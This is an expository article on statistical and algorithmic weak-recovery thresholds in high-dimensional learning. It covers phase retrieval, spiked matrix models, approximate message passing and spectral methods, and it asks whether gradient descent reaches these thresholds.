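# Weak-recovery thresholds in high-dimensional learning, and whether gradient descent reaches them

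## The recovery problem and its thresholds

In high-dimensional statistics, a weak-recovery threshold is the number of samples per dimension above which some method can estimate a hidden direction in noisy data better than a random guess. Such thresholds appear in signal processing, random matrix theory and, more recently, the theory of neural networks, where researchers use them to study when training discovers the few input features that matter. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) separates the question of whether the observations hold enough information to recover the unknown from the question of whether an efficient algorithm can extract it. Since most neural networks learn by gradient descent, researchers also ask whether gradient descent does as well as the best efficient algorithm.

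The standard test case is phase retrieval. In X-ray crystallography and optics, detectors record the strength of a wave but not its phase, and the task is to reconstruct the signal from the strengths alone. In the simplest real-valued version, each measurement is the square of a projection of the signal, so the projection's sign is lost.

### The teacher-student set-up

Locating a threshold exactly requires knowing the true parameter that the method should recover. Theorists therefore use the teacher-student set-up, which Gardner and Derrida introduced for the perceptron, an early model of a neuron. The teacher draws a hidden parameter from a distribution called the prior and uses it to generate data through a probabilistic rule. The student receives the data, together with some or all of the information about the prior and the rule, and tries to reconstruct the parameter. For phase retrieval,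 the teacher picks a random unit vector w\* in d dimensions, draws n inputs x with independent standard Gaussian entries, computes the projection z = w\*·x for each, and gives the student the pairs (x, y), where y = z².

In the Bayes-optimal case, the student has the correct prior and the correct rule, so it can in principle write down the posterior, the probability of every candidate w given the data. The posterior mean minimizes the mean squared error. In the mismatched case, some of that knowledge is missing or wrong. A neural network fitted to phase-retrieval data is usually a mismatched student, because its activation function is not the square and it does not have the prior.

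In the high-dimensional limit, the number of samples n and the number of unknowns d both grow while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed, whereas classical statistics keeps d fixed as n grows. At α = 2, for example, there are always two samples per unknown. In the high-dimensional limit, random fluctuations average out, and performance plotted against α can develop a kink or a jump at one precise value, called the threshold. At any finite d the curve is smooth, and it sharpens as d grows.

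### Overlap, weak recovery and perfect recovery

The overlap between an estimate ŵ and the hidden direction is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

|ŵ·w\*| / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w\*‖).

The absolute value is there because w\* and −w\* produce identical data in phase retrieval, and no method could tell them apart.

A random guess typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with w\*. If we choose the axes so that w\* lies along the first one, the overlap of a random unit vector is the size of its first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. At d = 10,000 this is 0.01, an angle of about 89.4 degrees. An overlap of 0.1 is then ten standard deviations out, and a random guess reaches it about once in 10²³ tries.

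Weak recovery means that the overlap stays above some fixed positive constant as d grows. *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval* (Mondelli and Montanari, 2017) requires this of the average overlap. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) requires it to hold with probability tending to 1, which is slightly stronger. Under either definition, a measurement at a single d cannot establish weak recovery. For example, an overlap of 0.05 at d = 10,000 is five times chance. The method achieves weak recovery if the overlap stays at 0.05 as d grows, but not if it keeps shrinking in proportion to chance, which would bring it to 0.005 at d = 1,000,000.

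Perfect recovery, also called "strong recovery" or "almost exact recovery", means that the overlap tends to 1. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) find that perfect recovery at a finite sample ratio typically requires noiseless labels.

Most of the theory still concentrates on weak recovery, because reaching it uses most of the samples. In *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) divide a training run into a search phase, while the overlap is still near zero, and a descent phase after it. They prove that, except in the easiest problems, the share of the data used in the descent phase vanishes as the dimension grows. This is consistent with simulations of phase retrieval at d = 512 in *Topological Exploration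 of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026), where gradient descent from a random start achieved strong recovery whenever it recovered the signal at all.

### Three data models

The spiked matrix model goes back to Johnstone in 2001, as *A Non-Asymptotic Framework for Approximate Message Passing in Spiked Models* (2022) recounts. The student sees a single large matrix, a signal buried in noise. In the form that Miolane (2018), in *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation*, uses, with d for the dimension, it reads

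Y = √(λ/d) u uᵀ + Z,

where u is a hidden vector with entries of typical size 1, Z is a symmetric matrix of standard Gaussian noise, and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. At d = 10,000 and λ = 1, the signal contributes about 0.01 to each entry and the noise about 1. No single entry says anything useful, but there are some d² entries and only d unknowns. Lesieur, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2017), in *Constrained Low-rank Matrix Estimation*, point out that this 1/√d scaling is the one at which the problem is neither trivially easy nor trivially impossible. With only one matrix there is no n, and λ takes the place of α: the leading eigenvector of Y starts to correlate with u when λ passes 1, the BBP transition. (Conventions for λ differ. Some authors use a unit vector for the signal, and their λ is then the square root of Miolane's once the noise has the same scale.) A close relative, the spiked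 covariance model, does have samples. The student sees n Gaussian vectors whose variance is 1 in every direction except along u, where it is 1 + λ, and the ratio α = n/d returns.

In the single-index model, also called the generalized linear model, each label depends on its input through one projection:

y = g(z, ε), with z = w\*·x,

where g is the link function and ε is noise. Taking g = z gives linear regression, g = sign(z) the perceptron, and g = z² phase retrieval.

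The multi-index model allows a fixed number k of hidden directions:

y = g(z₁, …, z_k, ε), with z_j = w_j\*·x.

A two-layer neural network with k neurons is a multi-index model, and so is the parity problem, in which the label is the product of the signs of several projections of the input. Relabelling the projection directions may leave the data unchanged, so the target is the subspace they span. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (Troiani, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines weak recovery of a subspace as a non-vanishing overlap with every direction in it.

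All three problems involve learning low-rank structure. In the spiked model, the signal u uᵀ is a rank-one matrix. In phase retrieval, the label is y = xᵀ(w\*w\*ᵀ)x, a linear measurement of the rank-one matrix w\*w\*ᵀ. For the general case, *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) collects the hidden directions as the rows of a k × d matrix. Its rank is at most k however large d becomes, and learning the features means finding its row space. The survey also recalls that the average of y(xxᵀ − I) over the data distribution is a matrix whose range lies inside that row space. For phase retrieval this average equals 2w\*w\*ᵀ, so the same average over finitely many samples behaves much like a spiked matrix, with the sampling error as the noise.

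Whether a positive threshold exists depends on the link function. In linear regression, the average of yx over the samples points towards w\*. Without label noise, its overlap with w\* is about √(α/(1+α)), which is 0.30 at α = 0.1, so weak recovery is possible at any α > 0. In phase retrieval, this average carries no signal because, given y, the projection z is +√y or −√y with equal probability, and the two cancel. Weighting x by any other function of y does not help. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, call such a direction hard, and warn that the word does not have its complexity-theory meaning. A single model can have both easy and hard directions. If y depends on z₁ and z₂ through a generic function that is unchanged when they are swapped, the direction of their sum is easy and the direction of their difference is hard.

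### The loss, its gradient and its Hessian

Gradient descent minimizes a loss, which measures how badly a candidate w fits the data, rather than computing a posterior. For phase retrieval, one choice of loss is the average of (y − (w·x)²)² over the n samples. The gradient lists the slope of the loss along each of the d coordinates of w and points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. The Hessian is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The loss curves upwards along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and downwards along those with negative eigenvalues. Where the gradient is zero, a small step either way along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue therefore lowers the loss.

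In phase retrieval with unlimited data, the average loss becomes the population loss, which is 4(1 − m²) for a unit vector w with overlap m. A random start has m close to 0, where the gradient is of little use for finding w\* because the slope has size 8m, or only 0.08 at m = 0.01. The curvature is more useful, because at m = 0 the loss bends down towards w\* and, on the sphere of unit vectors, is flat in every other direction. With finitely many samples, sampling noise enters the Hessian, and if α is too small it hides the direction of w\*.

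"Gradient descent" covers several procedures, and results for one need not hold for another. Full-batch gradient descent computes every step from all n samples. Gradient flow is its limit as the step size goes to zero, a smooth path described by a differential equation. One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), also called online SGD, takes each step from a fresh sample and then discards it, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. Repeated-pass SGD also uses one sample or a small batch per step but reuses the data.

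Reusing data can greatly help or hinder gradient descent. In one-pass descent, the average step is a gradient step on the population loss, and the difficulty is the noise in each step. A method that revisits its samples descends the empirical loss, which may contain traps that the population loss lacks, and its weights come to depend on the data used to compute the next gradient. That dependence can also help. Troiani and colleagues cite problems in which full-batch descent achieves weak recovery in a bounded number of steps with n proportional to d, while one-pass descent needs n to grow as a higher power of d.

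### α_IT, α_alg and α_GD

The information-theoretic threshold α_IT is the smallest sample ratio at which some estimator achieves weak recovery, with no limit on computing time. Bruna and Hsu, for example, describe an estimator that searches a fine grid over all possible subspaces for the candidate with the highest likelihood, and the size of this grid grows exponentially with d.

The algorithmic threshold α_alg is the smallest ratio at which the best known efficient method succeeds, where efficient means a running time polynomial in d. Nobody has proved that all other efficient methods fail below this threshold. In the models above, the reference method is usually approximate message passing (AMP), an iterative algorithm whose overlap at each step follows from a small recursion. α_alg equals α_IT in some models and exceeds it in others. Defilippis and colleagues show that for certain symmetric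 link functions, the ratio α_alg/α_IT grows without bound as the noise increases.

The gradient-descent threshold α_GD is the smallest ratio at which a specified form of gradient descent achieves weak recovery. Its value depends on the loss, the model and the starting point. For example, *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* notes that starting with some overlap with the signal changes the threshold. α_GD can be much larger than α_alg. For a single neuron trained on noiseless phase retrieval from a random start, Montanari and Wang predict an α_GD of about 6, while α_alg is 1/2.

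The usual order is α_IT ≤ α_alg ≤ α_GD. The first inequality follows from the definitions, but the second is only partly proved. With suitable components, AMP is provably optimal among first-order methods, including gradient descent, that run for a bounded number of steps. From a random start, however, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows with log d to find a hard direction. For runs that long, the inequality rests on the conjecture that no efficient algorithm beats α_alg.

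### Two ambiguities in the literature

Authors use "Bayes-optimal threshold" to mean either the point at which the exact posterior becomes informative, α_IT, or the point at which AMP run with the correct prior and rule begins to work, α_alg. This is understandable because message passing matches the Bayes-optimal estimator everywhere outside a region called the hard phase, as *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) explains. Inside that region, the two meanings can differ. Barbier and colleagues give an example in which the hidden weights are all +1 or −1 and the label depends only on whether |z| exceeds a cutoff. When the cutoff makes both labels equally common, the optimal estimator jumps from chance to perfect recovery at α = 1, while AMP stays at chance up to α = 1.36. Troiani and colleagues explicitly warn that their own AMP threshold may or may not coincide with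 the statistically optimal one.

"Reaching the threshold" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the number of samples a method needs grows with the same power of d as for the best possible method, for example that n proportional to d is enough (the exponent question). Or it may mean that the method succeeds at the same α (the constant question). A single neuron that needs α = 6 when 1/2 is achievable has the optimal exponent, but its constant is twelve times too large. Most theorems about neural networks concern the exponent, often only up to logarithmic factors, and Montanari and Wang wrote in 2026 that no sharp results on the constant existed. The two questions are easy to confuse in an experiment at a single dimension. At d = 10,000, a method that needs 6d samples uses 60,000 and one that needs d log d uses about 92,000, and only runs at several dimensions can show that the second requirement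 grows faster than d.

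## Computing the statistical and algorithmic thresholds

In many of these models, theorists can compute α_IT and α_alg exactly, constants included, from a single function of the squared overlap q, which physicists call the potential or the free entropy. The position of its highest peak gives the overlap of the best possible estimator, but approximate message passing climbs from q = 0 and stops at the first peak it reaches. The spiked matrix model is the example that needs the least algebra, and its signal-to-noise ratio λ takes the place of α.

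### The posterior mean and the potential

Take Y = √(λ/d) u uᵀ + Z again, and suppose that the entries of u are independent draws from a known prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Since u and −u produce the same matrix, the student estimates u uᵀ. The optimal estimator is again the posterior mean, here the average of x xᵀ over all candidates x. The weight of each candidate is its prior probability times

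exp( Σ_{i<j} [ √(λ/d) x_i x_j Y_ij − (λ/2d) x_i² x_j² ] ).

If the entries are ±1, there are 2^d candidates, which is too many to average over directly when d = 10,000. Theorists instead study the free entropy, which is the logarithm of the candidates' total weight, averaged over the data and divided by d. Its derivative with respect to λ is (1 − MMSE)/4, where MMSE is the smallest achievable mean squared error per entry of u uᵀ. With a formula for the free entropy, they can therefore find the MMSE without computing the estimator.

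The formula reduces the d-dimensional problem to the estimation of a single number. Suppose that the student already has estimates of every entry except u_i, with squared overlap q. Combining them with row i of Y gives a noisy measurement of u_i, equal to √(λq) u_i plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Write mmse(γ) for the smallest error in estimating one entry from √γ u_i plus such noise. An estimate made this way has squared overlap 1 − mmse(λq), and if all entries are to be estimated equally well, then

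q = 1 − mmse(λq).

The potential that Miolane uses is

F(q) = ψ(λq) − λq²/4,

where ψ is the free entropy of the one-entry problem, whose slope is ψ′(γ) = (1 − mmse(γ))/2. Setting the slope of F to zero gives back the equation for q. As d grows, the free entropy of the full problem tends to the maximum of F over q ≥ 0. For all but a countable set of λ, this maximum lies at a single point q\*, and the MMSE tends to 1 − q\*².

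Physicists first found formulas of this kind by the replica method. They averaged the r-th power of the total weight for whole numbers r, as though r copies of the student shared the same data, and then extended the result to r near 0. This extension has no general justification, but mathematicians have since proved the formula for the spiked matrix by other means.

### Approximate message passing

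AMP produces a sequence of vectors by the rule

x^{t+1} = (Y/√d) f_t(x^t) − b_t f_{t−1}(x^{t−1}).

The function f_t replaces each coordinate by the posterior mean of that entry in the one-entry problem, which is where the prior enters. The number b_t is the average derivative of f_t over the coordinates. Without the last term, and with f_t equal to the identity, the rule would be power iteration, the repeated multiplication by a matrix that converges to its leading eigenvector. The last term, the Onsager correction, is needed because x^t already depends on Y, so that multiplying by Y again feeds part of the previous estimate back in. With the correction, x^t behaves like a multiple of the signal plus independent Gaussian noise, and the squared overlap follows the state evolution

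q_{t+1} = 1 − mmse(λq_t).

Its fixed points are the stationary points of F. Since q_{t+1} − q_t = (2/λ)F′(q_t), AMP always moves uphill on F. It cannot pass a stationary point, because q_{t+1} is an increasing function of q_t. AMP therefore ends at the first local maximum above its starting point.

The function F(q) gives both thresholds. The statistical threshold is the λ at which the global maximum of F moves away from q = 0. The algorithmic threshold is the λ at which q = 0 stops being a local maximum, so that a tiny overlap grows instead of shrinking. For every prior with mean 0 and variance 1, mmse(γ) ≈ 1 − γ when γ is small, so near q = 0 we have q_{t+1} ≈ λq_t and F(q) ≈ λ(λ − 1)q²/4. The algorithmic threshold is therefore λ = 1 for all these priors, which is also the BBP transition.

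### Three priors for the spiked matrix

With a Gaussian prior, mmse(γ) = 1/(1 + γ), and the fixed-point equation becomes q = λq/(1 + λq). Its solutions are q = 0 and

q = 1 − 1/λ,

the second of which is positive only for λ > 1. The potential has a single peak, at zero up to λ = 1 and at 1 − 1/λ afterwards, so the statistical and algorithmic thresholds coincide. At λ = 2 the squared overlap is 0.5, an overlap of 0.71. The leading eigenvector of Y has the same overlap, so AMP gains nothing over it. This makes sense, since a Gaussian prior gives no structure to exploit.

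If the entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the posterior mean of one entry is a hyperbolic tangent, and the equation becomes

q = E[tanh(λq + √(λq) Z)],

with Z a standard Gaussian. At λ = 2 its positive solution is about 0.62, an overlap of 0.79. Knowing that the entries are ±1 therefore improves the estimate, but the threshold does not move. Below λ = 1 the potential again peaks only at zero.

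A sparse prior can separate the two thresholds. Miolane takes entries that are large and positive with probability p and slightly negative otherwise, with the two values chosen to give mean 0 and variance 1. This corresponds to looking for a small community in a large, dense network. At p = 0.05, the values are 4.36 and −0.23, and the statistical threshold is about λ = 0.6, but AMP and the leading eigenvector still need λ > 1.

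When λ is between 0.6 and 1, the potential has two peaks, one at q = 0 and a higher one at a large q, with a valley between them. There are two peaks because good estimates of some entries make the others much easier to estimate. Suppose λ = 0.8 and the current squared overlap is 0.8. The noisy measurements of large and small entries then differ by 4.59 × √0.64, or 3.7 standard deviations of the noise, so the student can tell most large entries from small ones. If the current squared overlap is only 0.02, the difference is 0.6 standard deviations, and the next estimate is worse than the current one. So an estimate that starts close to the signal improves, and one that starts near chance falls back to chance.

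This gives three phases. In the impossible phase, the highest peak is at q = 0. In the hard phase, there is a higher peak elsewhere, but q = 0 is still a local maximum, so the posterior mean carries information that AMP does not recover. In the easy phase, q = 0 is no longer a peak. For this family of priors, the hard phase exists only when p is below ½ − 1/(2√3), about 0.21.

The hard phase also delayed the proof of the formula, because one way to prove it is to show that AMP's error equals the optimal error, and in the hard phase the two differ. *Mutual information for symmetric rank-one matrix estimation* (2016) notes that an earlier proof through AMP required the signal not to be too sparse, and uses ideas from coding theory to cover more cases. Later proofs cover general priors. *All-or-nothing statistical and computational phase transitions in sparse spiked matrix estimation* (2020)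 compares AMP with the statistical limit for still sparser signals, whose fraction of non-zero entries shrinks as the dimension grows.

### The stability formula for single-index models

For labels y = g(w\*·x, ε), Barbier and colleagues proved the corresponding formula under technical conditions on the prior and the link function. It confirmed replica predictions for the perceptron that were decades old. When w\* has a Gaussian prior, the potential simplifies to

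Φ(q) = ½[q + log(1 − q)] + αΨ(q).

The first term comes from the prior and falls as q grows. To define Ψ, we write the projection as z = √q v + √(1 − q) s, where v and s are independent standard Gaussians, v is known from the current estimate, and s is not. Ψ(q) is the average log-probability of the label given v, so Ψ(q) − Ψ(0) measures how much information the label and v share. The Ψ term has more weight when there are more samples per dimension.

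The algorithmic threshold again depends only on the behaviour near q = 0. For small q, the probability of a label given v, divided by its overall probability, is

1 + √q v E[z | y] + (q/2)(v² − 1) E[z² − 1 | y] + …

Ψ(q) − Ψ(0) is then approximately half the mean square of everything after the 1. If E[z | y] is not always zero, this difference is proportional to q, while the first term of Φ lowers the potential by only about q²/4. The potential therefore increases with q near q = 0 for any α > 0, so there is no threshold. Troiani and colleagues show that a single AMP step then achieves weak recovery.

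If E[z | y] = 0 for every label, as for any even link function, the linear term disappears, and AMP needs a positive sample ratio to find w\*. (Montanari and Wang call any such direction hard. Troiani and colleagues call it easy if some finite α is enough for AMP, and hard only if none is.) Since (v² − 1)² averages 2, the gain is (q²/4) E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²], and

Φ(q) − Φ(0) ≈ (q²/4) ( α E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²] − 1 ).

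So q = 0 stops being a local maximum when α passes the value given by

1/α_alg = E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²].

Without the label, the expected value of z² is 1. The inner expectation is the amount by which seeing the label changes this value, and the outer expectation averages the square of that change over all labels. In state evolution, each AMP step multiplies a small q by α/α_alg.

In noiseless phase retrieval y = z², so E[z² − 1 | y] is simply y − 1. Its mean square is E[(z² − 1)²] = 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and

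α_alg = 1/2.

No other single-index model with E[z | y] = 0 has a lower α_alg, because z² − 1 has a mean square of 2, and averaging it over the projections that share a label cannot increase that. For example, if the label indicates only whether |z| exceeds 0.674, both labels are equally common, and the expected value of z² − 1 is 0.857 above the cutoff and −0.857 below it. The mean square of these two values is 0.735, so α_alg is 1.36, as given in the earlier section.

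Mondelli and Montanari proved that the formula describes AMP's behavior on both sides of the threshold. Below it, AMP loses even a small positive initial overlap, while above it, the point of zero overlap is unstable. They also treat complex-valued phase retrieval, where the threshold is 1 instead of 1/2. They offer the intuition that the complex problem has twice as many real unknowns but the same number of equations. Label noise of small variance σ² raises the complex threshold to about 1 + σ².

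With several hidden directions, the matrix zzᵀ − I replaces z² − 1. Troiani and colleagues define G(y) = E[zzᵀ − I | y] and show that 1/α_alg is the largest Frobenius norm of E[G(y) M G(y)] over matrices M with Frobenius norm 1. For the two-direction parity sign(z₁z₂), G has zeros on the diagonal and ±2/π off the diagonal, which gives α_alg = π²/4 ≈ 2.47. For the parity of three or more signs, G is zero, so AMP fails at every fixed α.

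Learning one direction can also make others easier to learn. For y = z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃), AMP learns the first direction above α ≈ 0.575. Once AMP has partly learned z₁, the sign term acts like a parity of two signs, and AMP learns the other two directions above α = π²/4. Simulations at d = 500, averaged over 72 runs, agree with these predictions.

### Why no method does better in phase retrieval

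The stability formula gives only an upper bound on α_IT, because the potential could have a local maximum at q = 0 and a higher peak elsewhere, as with the sparse spiked matrix. Mondelli and Montanari ruled this out for phase retrieval with a signal drawn uniformly from the sphere.

Their proof compares the true labels with labels drawn independently of the inputs. If the two are nearly indistinguishable, the labels contain almost no information about w\*. The comparison involves an average over pairs of candidate signals, and pairs whose cosine is m contribute two factors. The first is the share of such pairs, roughly (1 − m²)^{d/2}, because most pairs of directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular. The second measures how well the two candidates agree about the labels, and it equals f(m)^n for a function f that depends on the link. In noiseless phase retrieval f(m) = 1/(1 − m²),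 so the product is

(1 − m²)^{d/2 − n}.

For n < d/2 the exponent is positive, and every pair with m ≠ 0 contributes an exponentially small amount. For example, at d = 1,000 and n = 400, pairs with m = 0.5 contribute about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Only unrelated pairs remain, so the best estimator does no better than chance. In the theorem, the labels have a little noise, which tends to zero after d tends to infinity. The theorem and the stability formula together give α_IT = α_alg = 1/2.

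This equality depends on the prior. Barbier and colleagues also consider signals in which only a fraction ρ of the entries are non-zero, and find that almost exact recovery is statistically possible once α > ρ. But AMP stays at chance up to α = 1/2 for every fixed ρ, because for zero-mean priors the stability formula involves only the variance. At ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, for example, a student with unlimited computing time could recover the signal almost exactly, while AMP does no better than chance. This gap arises because the student doesn't see the signs of z. If the student sees z itself, AMP's threshold for almost exact recovery falls to zero along with ρ.

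### Perfect recovery and the start from a random guess

Weak and perfect recovery have separate thresholds, and AMP can match the best estimator at one and miss the other. For phase retrieval, Chen, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, write the state evolution in terms of r = q/(1 − q), the ratio of signal to noise in AMP's estimate:

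r_{t+1} = α(1 + r_t)[(1 + r_t) m(r_t) − r_t],

where m(r) = E[G² tanh²(rG|G| + √r W|G|)] and G and W are independent standard Gaussians. For small r the right-hand side is close to 2αr, which gives the weak-recovery threshold of 1/2 again. For very large r the bracket tends to 1 and r grows by a factor of α per step, so an estimate that is already nearly perfect goes on improving whenever α > 1. In between, however, the map has a positive fixed point as long as α is below about 1.13, and AMP gets stuck there.

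AMP's final overlap therefore climbs from 0 to about 0.92 as α rises from 1/2 to 1.13, then jumps to 1. Perfect recovery is statistically possible from α = 1, so the interval from 1 to 1.13 is a hard phase for perfect recovery, although weak recovery has no hard phase. The table compares these values with those for two other noiseless models from Barbier and colleagues, both with hidden weights of ±1.

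| Model | Weak recovery, best estimator | Weak recovery, AMP | Perfect recovery, best estimator | Perfect recovery, AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase retrieval, dense signal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Perceptron, ±1 weights | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Label for \|z\| above 0.674, ±1 weights | 1 | 1.36 | 1 | 1.57 |

In the last row, perfect recovery needs at least d labels, because there are d unknown bits and each label carries at most one bit. The best estimator matches this bound. The decimals in the table come from evaluating the formulas numerically, without formal bounds on the numerical error.

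All of this assumes that AMP starts with some overlap, however small. A random guess has an overlap of only about 1/√d, and the classical proofs of state evolution cover a bounded number of steps, too few for such an overlap to grow to a constant. For noiseless phase retrieval, Chen and colleagues proved that AMP from a random start achieves weak recovery for every α > 1/2, and any fixed accuracy for α above 1.13, in a number of steps proportional to log n.

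In the first phase of such a run, each step multiplies the overlap by about √(2α) and adds random noise of size about 1/√d, which is as large as the overlap. Because √(2α) is greater than 1, the steps amplify this noise until the overlap reaches order n^{−1/4}. The overlap is then much larger than the noise added at each step and grows exponentially to a constant, after which state evolution describes the run. Ignoring the noise, growing from 0.01 to 0.5 at d = 10,000 takes about 11 steps at α = 1 but almost 400 at α = 0.51. These early steps approximate a spectral method, the subject of the next section. For multi-index models, Troiani and colleagues conjecture that a random start works in the same way, and their simulations support this, but no general proof exists.

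### Noise and the noise sensitivity exponent

The stability formula allows α_alg to be very large when the label says little about z². Mondelli and Montanari construct an extreme case, a noisy two-valued label for which E[z² − 1 | y] is exactly zero. There α_alg is infinite, while α_IT is finite. Their example needs careful tuning, but Defilippis and colleagues show that ordinary noise can produce a large gap without any. They study

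y = √λ σ(w\*·x) + ξ,

where σ is an even function, ξ is standard Gaussian noise, and λ is now the signal-to-noise ratio of the labels. The noise sensitivity exponent β of σ is the smallest positive whole number for which

E[σ(z)^β (z² − 1)] ≠ 0.

They prove that, as λ tends to 0, the algorithmic threshold α_alg grows in proportion to λ^{−β}, while α_IT grows only in proportion to 1/λ. The ratio α_alg/α_IT therefore stays bounded when β = 1 and diverges when β > 1.

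Powers of σ appear because weak signals allow an expansion of the label's probability. Given z, the density of y is a Gaussian bell curve centred at √λ σ(z). For small λ its Taylor series contains the terms √λ σ(z), λσ(z)², λ^{3/2}σ(z)³ and so on, each times a polynomial in y. The stability formula averages each term against z² − 1, and every term before the β-th averages to zero. What remains is

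E[z² − 1 | y] ≈ λ^{β/2} (μ_β/β!) He_β(y),

where μ_β = E[σ(z)^β (z² − 1)] and He_β is the Hermite polynomial of degree β, whose mean square is β!. Squaring, averaging and inverting gives

α_alg ≈ β! / (μ_β² λ^β).

When β = 2, the labels have no correlation with z² − 1, so a method that starts near zero overlap has to use their squares. Squaring turns a signal of size √λ into one of size λ, while the noise stays at size 1. An exhaustive search avoids this loss by comparing the labels directly with σ(w·x) for each candidate w, including those close to w\*. Each sample then contributes evidence of order λ, and singling out one direction among exponentially many takes evidence of order d, so n has to be of order d/λ.

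Two activations with variance 1 show the difference. For σ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, μ₁ = √2, so β = 1 and α_alg ≈ 1/(2λ). The statistical threshold has the same leading value. For σ(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 8, so β = 2 and α_alg ≈ 1/(32λ²). The potential for this second activation is approximately ½[q + log(1 − q)] + αλq⁴/2. Its peak near q = 0.8 becomes higher than the one at zero when α is about 2/λ, which is the statistical threshold. To leading order, the thresholds are as follows.

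| Activation | Threshold | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (z² − 1)/√2, β = 1 | α_IT | 500 | 5,000 |
| | α_alg | 500 | 5,000 |
| (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, β = 2 | α_IT | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| | α_alg | 31,000 | 3,100,000 |

For the second activation, making the labels ten times noisier, in terms of λ, raises the ratio of the two thresholds from about 16 to about 160.

Phase retrieval has β = 1, as does every even function that correlates with z² − 1. Most other even functions have β = 2, including all non-constant even polynomials of degree below 20 without this correlation. Functions with larger exponents exist, but they usually have to be fine-tuned. Both thresholds correspond to a number of samples proportional to d, so they differ only in the constant of proportionality, which can be enormous.

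### Learning the separate units of a wide network

The same exponent governs a model with little or no label noise. A committee machine is a two-layer network whose output is an equally weighted sum of its hidden units:

y = (1/√k) Σ_j σ(w_j\*·x) + noise.

A student can learn something about such a network without telling its units apart, for instance by finding only the direction of the sum of the w_j\*. The student specializes when it also gains information about the differences between the units.

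When learning one unit, the other k − 1 units contribute a sum of many independent terms, which looks like Gaussian noise for large k. The unit's own contribution has size 1/√k, so learning it is a single-index problem with λ of about 1/k. For even activations, Defilippis and colleagues prove that α_alg grows in proportion to k^β for both weak recovery and specialization, while the statistical threshold for specialization is proportional to k. There are kd weights to learn, so α = k means one sample per weight. If β = 2, the number of samples AMP needs per weight grows in proportion to k, which is a factor of about 100 for a network with 100 units, up to constants.

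When σ is not even, AMP typically finds the direction of the sum at any α > 0, and only specialization has a threshold. The results here rest on statistical-physics calculations and on the assumption that the solution is symmetric across units. The calculations predict that the best estimator specializes once α slightly exceeds k. AMP specializes at an α proportional to k if β = 1, but if β > 1 it stays unspecialized at least while α is much smaller than k^{3/2}. Defilippis and colleagues think this bound is probably too low, and leave open whether the true threshold grows as k^β, as it does for even activations.

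## Reaching the algorithmic threshold with a spectral method

The AMP thresholds of the last section assume a starting point with some overlap with the signal, and nobody has proved that AMP works from a random guess when there are several hidden directions. A spectral method needs no such starting point. It builds a matrix from the data and uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as its estimate. The BBP transition determines when this eigenvector correlates with the signal.

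### The BBP transition

We can divide the spiked matrix by √d and write it as

Y/√d = θ v vᵀ + W, with θ = √λ,

where v is the signal scaled to length 1 and W is symmetric noise whose entries have variance 1/d. Without a signal, the eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2, with a density shaped like a semicircle. This is the bulk, and its upper edge is at 2. The eigenvectors of W point in random directions, so their overlap with v is only about 1/√d.

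With the signal added, a number x above the edge is an eigenvalue if

θ vᵀ(x − W)⁻¹v = 1.

Because v is independent of W, the quantity vᵀ(x − W)⁻¹v is close to the average of 1/(x − μ) over all eigenvalues μ in the bulk, which is (x − √(x² − 4))/2. This average equals 1 at the edge and falls as x grows. It can therefore equal 1/θ at some x above the edge only if θ > 1. In that case there is one outlier, at

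x = θ + 1/θ.

The outlier eigenvalue's eigenvector is proportional to (x − W)⁻¹v, and its squared overlap with the signal is 1 − 1/θ² = 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 2, the outlier is at 2.12. Below λ = 1, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge and its eigenvector's overlap with the signal tends to zero.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found the transition in sample covariance matrices. In the spiked covariance model, the student averages xxᵀ over n Gaussian samples with variance 1 + λ along u and 1 in every other direction. The upper edge of the bulk is (1 + 1/√α)², and an outlier appears when

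α > 1/λ².

The outlier and the squared overlap of its eigenvector are then

(1 + λ)(1 + 1/(αλ)) and (1 − 1/(αλ²)) / (1 + 1/(αλ)).

For λ = 0.5, the threshold is α = 4. At α = 8, the edge is at 1.83, the outlier is at 1.88, and the overlap is 0.63. At α = 2, the edge is at 2.91, far above the true variance of 1.5 along u, so sampling noise alone produces directions along which the data appear to vary more than they actually do along u.

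### Turning labels into weights

In phase retrieval, the inputs have the same variance in every direction, so their sample covariance contains no information about w\*. The student therefore weights each sample by a function T of its label:

D = (1/n) Σ T(y_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

The expected value of D is a multiple of the identity plus E[T(y)(z² − 1)] w\*w\*ᵀ, which is a spike in the direction of w\*. The function T also determines how far the bulk spreads, so the T that gives the largest spike is not necessarily the best.

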